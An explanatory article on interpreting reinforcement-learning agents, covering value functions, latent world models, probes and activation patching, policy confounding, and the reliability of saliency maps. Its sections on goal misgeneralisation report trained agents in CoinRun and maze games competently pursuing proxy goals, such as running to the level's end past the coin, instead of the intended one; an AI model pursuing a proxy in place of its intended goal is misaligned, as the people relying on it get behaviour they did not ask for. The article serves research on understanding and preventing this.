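# Interpreting learned reinforcement-learning policies and world models

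## What are policies and world models, and what would it mean to explain one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot arm. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into an action. In current systems this function is usually a neural network, which can have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions. Nobody writes down the rules that either network follows. Researchers who interpret these networks try to find out why an agent acts as it does, what its networks represent, and whether its predictions match the environment it acts in.

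### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

At every step the environment is in some state, such as the position on a chessboard or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent receives an observation, which may show the whole state or only part of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The agent can see the same image of a door from many places in the maze, and each place may require a different action. Such an agent needs memory, and many designs provide this memory through a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step.

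The agent then picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent aims to maximize its return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward that arrives after a delay of *k* steps multiplied by γ to the power *k*. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state under that policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy.

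A corridor of three squares, similar to one Murphy uses, shows where the numbers come from. Stepping right from square 3 leads through an exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping left from square 1 leads to a dead end, which ends the episode with no reward. No other step gives a reward. The discount is 0.9, and the policy always steps right.

| Square | Q-value of stepping left | Q-value of stepping right |
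|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

A step right from square 3 earns the reward at once, so its Q-value is 1. A step right from square 2 has a Q-value of 0.9 because the reward comes one step later, and from square 1 the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step left from square 2 puts the agent in square 1, where the best Q-value is 0.81, so the step left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

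These values depend on the corridor, the discount and the policy. With a discount of 0, only the last step through the exit has any value. With a discount of 1, the agent loses nothing by taking longer, so moving left and moving right are worth the same in squares 2 and 3. With a discount of 0.9 and a policy that chooses left or right at random with equal probability, the values of the three squares would fall to about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, because the agent would often wander into the dead end.

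Every entry in the table obeys one relation, the Bellman equation. In words, the Q-value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted Q-value of whatever the policy does next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action that the policy picks there. E is the average over all random outcomes. For a step right from square 2, the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For the best possible policy, *a′* is the action with the highest Q-value in *s′*.

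The equation also gives a way to learn. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent starts with arbitrary Q-values. After each step, it moves the Q-value of the chosen action part of the way towards the observed reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next square. Suppose the table starts at zero and each update covers half the gap. The first time the agent leaves through the exit, the entry for stepping right from square 3 rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from square 2 to square 3, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for that step rises to 0.225. Further updates spread value backwards from the exit until the table settles. A video game has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. An explanation that cites a Q-value therefore cites an estimate, which may be wrong even when it determined the action.

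Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Many of them pair the policy network, called the actor, with a critic network that estimates values and is used only to train the actor.

### Agents with and without a world model

An agent that knew the environment's transitions and rewards could compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation exactly, but it usually knows neither. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two main families of methods by how they deal with this. A model-free agent estimates the average in the equation from steps it has taken. The Q-learner in the corridor does this, and its table records how good a step left is but not where the step leads. A model-based agent learns an approximation of the transitions and rewards and uses it in the equation.

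When observations are images, predicting every future pixel is slow, and much of the image is irrelevant to the task. Many model-based agents therefore use a latent world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines it by two learned functions. An encoder compresses the observations and actions so far into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A transition function takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Agents usually add small output networks called heads. A reward head predicts the reward for a step, and a value head predicts the return from there on. Some designs also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image.

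In the corridor, the encoder would turn a camera picture of square 2 into a latent state. Given the action "right", a good transition function would output the latent state for square 3. The reward head would give 0 and the value head 1, so the estimated value of moving right is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same calculation for "left" gives 0.729, so the agent can compare the two actions without taking either. It can also feed each predicted latent state back into the transition function with another action. A chain of predictions made this way, without new observations, is called an open-loop rollout.

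Three systems recur in the research on interpreting world models. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) has a decoder and trains its actor and critic on rollouts of the world model. It acts using the actor alone, without looking ahead. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, *TD-MPC2*, 2023) has no decoder. At each step, it tries many short action sequences in latent space, refines the promising ones and takes the first action of the result. MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019) learns to predict only rewards, values and its own policy, and picks moves by searching a tree of predicted latent states.

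These designs require different explanations. In DreamerV3, one network, the actor, chooses each action, although the world model shaped that network during training. TD-MPC2 and MuZero choose actions by search, so explaining an action means covering the transition function, the heads and the search procedure together. DreamerV3's decoder can turn the latent states of a rollout into images. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a full list of actions, and it produced the next 45 frames. MuZero has no such decoder, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that nothing requires its hidden state to match the true state of the environment.

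### What an explanation can be about

Suppose the corridor agent stands in square 2 and steps right. We might ask why it took this action now, and answer by naming the part of the camera picture that led to the decision or by citing the higher value of stepping right (0.9 against 0.729). We might also ask what the agent does in general, and answer "it always steps right". We might ask what goal it is pursuing, which its behavior may not reveal. If a green lamp hangs over the exit, an agent that heads for exits and an agent that heads for green lamps behave identically until somebody moves the lamp. If the agent has a world model, we can also ask what it predicts will happen, whether or not the prediction is correct.

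Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. The target may be the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps or a single action. Explanations of single actions fall into two groups. Feature importance identifies the parts of the observation that led to the action. Saulières counts 54 works in this group, and 32 of them use saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the agent's image. Expected outcomes justify an action by its likely results. Sequences get the least attention, with 13 works. In classifying how papers explain, the survey also separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy's form makes it readable (a short decision tree, for example), from post-hoc ones, which researchers produce after training for a policy that isn't readable in itself. The scheme does not treat the agent's goal as a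 separate target.

For any of these questions, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation matches what produced the behaviour, whether or not people find it convincing. For example, suppose a heat map highlights the exit in the corridor picture. Most viewers would accept it, because they would look at the exit themselves. If the network responds to the lamp instead, the map is plausible but unfaithful. We can test this by covering the lamp and seeing whether the agent still steps right.

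An explanation can also be accurate about the network but implausible to a person. One kind of explanation shows a slightly altered screen on which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières reproduces an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the altered screen is meant to change the agent's action from "move right" to "move left". He finds it unconvincing because Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the altered screen. His objection is about plausibility, and if the network does output "left" for that screen, the explanation is still accurate, though it shows something odd about the network.

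The word "faithful" has another technical use. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful when it keeps the full environment state and updates it as the real environment would. An explanation, by contrast, is faithful when it matches the network it describes, including the network's mistakes, so a world model that predicts badly can still have a perfectly faithful explanation.

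### Probes, steering and patching

Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which explanation is faithful, so they also study activations, the numbers that a network's units output for a given observation. For example, a policy network for a corridor with an exit at either the left or right end might have a hidden layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 1 when the exit is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, while h₂ is roughly −1, 0 or 1 in squares 1, 2 and 3. The last layer selects a step right if h₁ is positive and a step left otherwise. A researcher new to this network sees pairs of numbers and does not know what they represent or how the last layer uses them.

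A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen quantity from activations. Here the researcher records h₁ and h₂ in many situations, notes the true square each time, fits a simple formula that predicts the square, and tests it on situations held back from the fitting. The usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Suppose the probe predicts 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 for squares 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 0.08. The square numbers deviate from their average of 2 by −1, 0 and 1, so the squared deviations add up to 2. R² is then 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts 2 scores 0, and a probe less accurate than that scores below zero.

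The score depends on the kind of probe. In a simulation with a known state, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes then did poorly, but nonlinear probes kept an R² of 1, because the information was all still there in nonlinear form. A very flexible probe, however, may compute the quantity itself from information that the network never combines. One safeguard is a control in which the true answers are shuffled, which shows how well a probe does when there is nothing to find. Even when a probe can read a quantity, the network may not use it. In the example, the square is easy to read from h₂, but the last layer ignores h₂.

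To learn what the network uses, the researcher has to change something inside it. One way is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. The vector is often the difference between two average activations. Here the average of (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) when the exit is on the right and (−1, 0) when it is on the left, so the difference is (2, 0). If the agent stands in square 2 with the exit on its right and the researcher subtracts this vector, the activations become (−1, 0) and the agent walks left, away from the exit. Adding (0, 2) does not change its action. In real networks the size of the vector matters, because a large one can push a layer to values that no observation would produce, and the resulting behaviour may have little to do with how the network normally works.

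Activation patching avoids invented values by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the agent is in square 2 with the exit on the right, so its activations are (1, 0). In a separate run, it is in square 3 with the exit on the left, and its activations are (−1, 1). Copying only h₁ from the second run into the first gives (−1, 0), and the agent steps left. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 1), and it still steps right. The choice of direction therefore depends on h₁. In a network with thousands of activations, researchers patch layer by layer or unit by unit and measure how much each copy changes the output. The combination of copied and original values may still be one that the network never produces in an ordinary run.

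Steering and patching are activation interventions, which change a network's internal activations and show how its output responds. An environment intervention changes the world, for instance by moving the exit, or changes the action taken in it, and shows what happens as a result. Setting h₁ to −1 makes the agent walk left, but whether there is an exit on that side depends on the corridor. Causal abstraction is one formal way to connect a network's inner workings with the structure of its environment. It maps a detailed system to a simpler causal model so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching results.

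## Why is a learned controller harder to explain than a classifier?

An image classifier turns one picture into one label. To explain why it labelled a photo "wolf", a researcher needs only the photo and the network, and anyone can check whether the label is right. A learned controller is often a similar network that outputs an action instead of a label, but the image and the action alone rarely show why the action was good. Many methods for explaining controllers come from work on classifiers, and Saulières suspects this is why so few of them deal with sequences of actions. Researchers explain either one of a classifier's decisions or the whole model, and they have divided explanations of agents in the same way.

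### Delayed consequences and memory

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a small environment called Key2Door, in which an agent needs a key from near the start of a corridor to open a door at the far end. If the agent walks past the key, nothing goes wrong until it reaches the door. The reason for picking up the key therefore lies many steps ahead, and it depends on what the agent does next, since the key is useless if the agent never goes to the door. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because labelling one photo does not change the next one.

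The agent in Key2Door sees where it is but not whether it has the key. Near the door, it should walk on if it has the key and turn back if it doesn't, but its observation is the same in both cases. Another environment, the Frozen T-Maze, shows a green or purple signal in the first cell only, and has a green goal and a purple goal at the other end. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 per step. Halfway through the maze, the right move depends on a colour the agent can no longer see. An explanation that only points to parts of the current image cannot account for that move, so the explanation must also cover what the agent remembers.

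### Data that the agent creates itself

People choose the photos that a classifier learns from, but an agent's own actions determine which states it meets. In the T-Maze, a trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location then reveals what the signal was, so the agent may not remember the colour at all and can still reach the right goal every time.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's representation keeps. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action, the expected reward differs between two cases:

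R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand average covers only states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means that somebody sets Φ(s) from outside, and the calculation allows every state that matches it. (The same definition applies to predictions of the next state.) Suppose Φ(s) is just the agent's location. Under the trained policy, standing on the green goal always brings a reward of 1, but if somebody places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be 1 or −1.

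To test for the effect, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from recent experience. They then added ice that pushed the agents from the upper path to the lower one and back. Returns on the icy maze rose early in training but fell once the agents settled on a fixed route. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that reuses old experience, performed optimally with and without ice when it stored the last 100,000 steps. When it stored only the last 10,000, it also got worse on the ice. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze, but random actions were not enough in Key2Door.

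These grid worlds are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic settings, though they cite earlier reports of agents choosing actions from timers, their own posture or their previous moves. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from the confounding in imitation learning, where the agent does not help create the misleading correlations. Policy confounding makes a controller harder to explain because "it follows the signal" and "it follows its usual path" describe ordinary runs equally well.

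### The reward may not be in the policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that explaining everything an agent does as an attempt to get reward confuses the training process with the network it produces. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward determines how training changes the network, making some actions more likely in some situations. The trained network need not represent reward or choose actions to obtain it.

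Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things equally. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it.

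Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The answer depends partly on the algorithm's design. MuZero and TD-MPC2 search for actions with high predicted returns, so an explanation of their choices can cite predicted reward literally. For a policy trained with PPO, someone would first have to show that the network represents reward. Even a reward predictor might respond to redness if redness and reward always went together in training.

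### One behaviour, several goals

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that just goes right then take the same path. We can write this with Bayes' rule, where τ is a recorded run:

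P(coin | τ) / P(right | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

If both goals make every training run equally likely, the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1, so even a thousand runs leave the odds unchanged. Once somebody moves the coin, the two goals lead to different paths, and a single run can shift the odds a lot.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead show a failure of capability. Their experiments covered four situations and were the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

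| Environment | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere | Usually went to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with line | Yellow line anywhere | Red line and yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

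In the last environment, only opening a chest brings reward, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped, but in the test half of the keys were useless. The mistaken goal of collecting keys was a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and the two were never identical, even in training.

More varied training helps, but the amount of variation needed differs between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

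*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few informative levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that follows a proxy goal, such as "go right". If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in 2% of training levels, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.02 of average return. Training that accepts any policy within 0.03 of the best can therefore accept this one. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, so it does not contradict the improvement in CoinRun at 2%.

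Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimize regret, the shortfall from the best return achievable on a level. An adversary chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret, so it keeps choosing informative levels as long as the agent ignores the intended goal. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible score against this adversary is also within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world mazes, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

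### Did the agent prefer colour?

An agent that chooses a yellow gem over a red line may do so because it cannot see the line, rather than because it prefers colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

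The researchers built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem. This seems to happen because agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that finds its goal through the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects and goes to the line, which has the familiar shape.

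Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and compared each agent's choices in two tests. Whether an agent preferred a green or a red line explained only 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one color channel, also split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. In another set of 512 agents, trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. An explanation of one trained network may therefore fail for another that differs only in its random seed.

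### Predicting goals from training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) examines whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young trained 12 agents in 8 × 8 mazes, each to reach a different object. The 12 objects combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from eight, which gave another 96 agents. For testing, they added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any. Adding agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze brought the total from 108 to 298.

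The agents' training had not taught them how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.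 Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the result considerably.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences without looking inside the agents. It represents an agent by ten numbers, *w*, and gives each object a value:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix fitted once for all agents. With one object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The model simulates each training stage by changing *w* to raise the value of that stage's goal towards a fixed level. This also changes the values of similar objects. If *w* starts at zero, the value of another object φ′, as a fraction of the goal's value, is

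(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%.

The model, fitted to all 298 agents, predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.28%, so earlier training mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.10%, which suggests that order had a small effect overall. Accuracy was only 79.03% in an evaluation that excluded the possibility of reaching neither object.

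The finding that shape dominates seems to contradict the earlier maze experiments, but the networks, image sizes and objects all differed. Brown and Young attribute the finding to the type of network they used. They trained only one agent per training history. Their many combinations support the general patterns, but the differences Ramanauskas and Şimşek found between seeds are a reason to be cautious about any single agent.

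### What behavioural tests can settle

A behavioural test can rule out a goal if the alternative goals would lead to different actions in that test. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the first experiments equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic network's value estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same reward.

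Even "go right" may be only approximately correct. When the coin was moved, agents trained with it always at the end missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have. Further tests could refine the description, but they can distinguish only between goals that somebody thinks to compare. The flaw in the red-line test also shows that an apparent preference may just reflect what the agent can see.

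Some differences between goals never affect behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, so testing an agent cannot show which version it has learned, whatever the environment. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with the coin problem, where testing the agent in a new environment can show which goal it learned. A similar limit, called value equivalence, applies to models of the environment.

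Observing an agent's behaviour is also not enough to determine the mechanism behind it. An agent that runs past the coin may not represent the coin internally, or it may represent it in activations that do not affect its actions. The run would look the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by examining the network, as they have since done with a maze-solving agent.

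## Do saliency maps show why an agent acted?

A saliency map scores each part of the input image by how strongly the output of the agent's network depends on it. This is a simple way to look beyond the agent's behaviour. If an agent runs past a coin, for example, the map may show whether the coin affects the network's output.

### Gradients, missing objects and blurred patches

Gradient methods compute the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means a tiny change to the pixel would change the output a lot. The calculation is fast, but *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found the resulting maps hard to interpret. The change that moves the output most may have no physical meaning and may produce a screen the game would never show.

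Object saliency removes whole objects instead. In the version that Saulières describes for Ms. Pac-Man, software finds objects by comparing the screen with stored templates, then paints over one of them, such as a ghost. The object's score is the resulting drop in the Q-value of the chosen action, Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a), where s̃ is the altered screen.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch at a time. They mix the current frame *I* with a blurred copy *A*:

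I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The mask *M* is highest at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score of the patch is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π stands for the policy network's raw outputs, one per action, before a softmax function turns them into probabilities. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. Blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction gives 256 patches for an 80 × 80 frame, and their scores form the map.

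Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down, and its outputs for these actions are 2, 1 and 0. These numbers are invented.

| Blurred patch | Outputs (up, stay, down) | Score | Probability of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | | 67% |
| Ball | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Opponent's paddle | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1.50 | 67% |
| Points display | 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.01 | 64% |

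For the ball, the score is ½ (1.0² + 0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.84. The opponent's paddle gets the highest score, but blurring it doesn't change the action probabilities, because it shifts every output equally and softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. So a patch can be bright on a saliency map without affecting the choice of action.

### Why the policy and value maps differ

Greydanus and colleagues studied actor-critic agents, in which one network outputs both a policy and a value estimate *V*. They made a second map for the value estimate, with the score ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². The two maps can differ because the value estimate is a prediction of future reward, while the policy determines the action. If blurring the opponent's paddle lowered the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 without affecting the action, the paddle would still score 0.08 on the value map.

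In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a trained agent's policy map centred on the ball and paddle. The value map highlighted one end of the wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel that would let the ball bounce along the top of the bricks and score quickly. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim, and the value map highlighted it later, shortly before the reward.

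Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions about those outcomes. A saliency map of an agent's value estimates explains predictions, so it can be entirely accurate and still not explain an action, particularly if the values come from a critic.

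To check their method against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels encoding the expert's move to each frame. Control agents received random pixels instead. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. In a survey of 31 students, the share who thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy fell from 48.4% to 25.8% after they saw the maps. The survey measured what people conclude from a map, as did a later experiment by Anderson and colleagues with 124 participants, which combined saliency maps with reward bars.

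The interpretations of ordinary agents' saliency maps had no such check. In Pong, the policy map centred on the agent's own paddle and largely left out the ball while the agent set up its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent. But their method blurs only the current frame, and these agents had a recurrent memory, so the network may have been using the ball's position from earlier frames.

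### From a bright region to a testable claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 claims treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

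Atrey and colleagues propose writing such claims in a fixed form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then test the claim with an environment intervention, changing other parts of the game while keeping the concept the same, and check whether the saliency follows the concept. Blurring changes only the pixels and can produce a screen that matches no state of the game, whereas moving an object changes the game's state, from which the game draws the new screen. Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games with adjustable states. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and made gradient, object and blur maps.

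Saliency maps for Breakout were taken to show that the agent had learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers moved the wall to the left and grew when they moved it to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as on its being a tunnel.

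In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. Researchers tested the claim that the agent used the score to follow a familiar route. They reset the display to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but saliency on the display stayed close to its original pattern over time. For object saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent depended on the display, as the maps suggested, but the maps gave little indication of how or how much.

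In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. With object maps, distance had almost no relation to saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference. The blur maps better show why the intervention matters, because nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13.

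These results show that a highlighted region is not necessarily the reason for an action, even when the agent's behaviour fits that explanation. They do not show that the maps are wrong about the network, since a blur score correctly measures how much that blur changes the output. The Breakout test measured saliency on the moved tunnel but not where the agent then sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at the tunnel. The agent may also have rarely seen a moved wall in training, and its network could respond differently for that reason alone.

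Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses. Greydanus and colleagues had already used them this way with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The agent's policy saliency map did not highlight the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. This could explain why the agent failed to avoid ghosts, and they could test that explanation by changing the reward.

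### Isolating what matters to the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem illustrated by the opponent's paddle in the Pong table. Its example is a chess position in which White's best move traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight the queen even though it plays no part in the trap. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and the blur method's formula highlights that pawn too.

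Their method, SARFA, first applies softmax to the Q-values of all actions and measures Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is missing. It then measures how much the shares of the other actions change relative to one another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 when they don't change. The final score is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

This score is high only if removing the feature lowers the chosen action's value relative to the others and barely changes how the other actions compare with each other. If we treat the outputs in the Pong table as Q-values, blurring the ball gives Δp = 0.34 and K = 0.96, so the ball scores 0.50. Blurring the opponent's paddle gives Δp = 0, so the paddle scores 0.

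Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players puzzles with and without saliency maps. The players solved 56.67% with no map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps and 40.84% with maps based on the formula of Greydanus and colleagues. This shows that SARFA's maps helped people find good moves, but it isn't direct evidence that the maps are faithful, since the program may have relied on pieces the maps didn't highlight.

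Removing features one at a time can also miss important features when either of two is enough to trigger an action. Suppose the corridor agent steps right if it sees either the exit or the green lamp above it. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. In this example, the first cue revealed raises the probability of stepping right from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a score of ½. The calculation needs the network's output for every subset of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets, so an exact calculation is infeasible for an image with 256 patches. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that approximation is necessary when there are many features.

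### How do the methods compare?

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that alter the input, using DQN agents for four Atari games. They first replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change considerably. The original blur maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer has the most direct effect on the action. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

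In a second test, they covered the whole screen and uncovered it gradually, starting with the most salient pixels. If a map is faithful, the output for the original action should recover quickly. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much an action's value exceeds the state's overall value. No method did best throughout. With a black covering, SARFA had the best advantage results in three of the four games, while methods that black out or mask parts of the screen tended to do better on Q-values. Most methods regularly highlighted the points display, which helps to predict future reward, but SARFA did not highlight it in any map the researchers looked at.

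The ranking also depended on what covered the screen. When the covering was random noise instead of black, random maps beat every method on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA improved when it used noise to make its maps, but those maps did only roughly as well as random ones in the black-covering test. A map therefore shows how sensitive an agent is to one kind of change, and different kinds can produce different results.

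### Newer tests on behaviour

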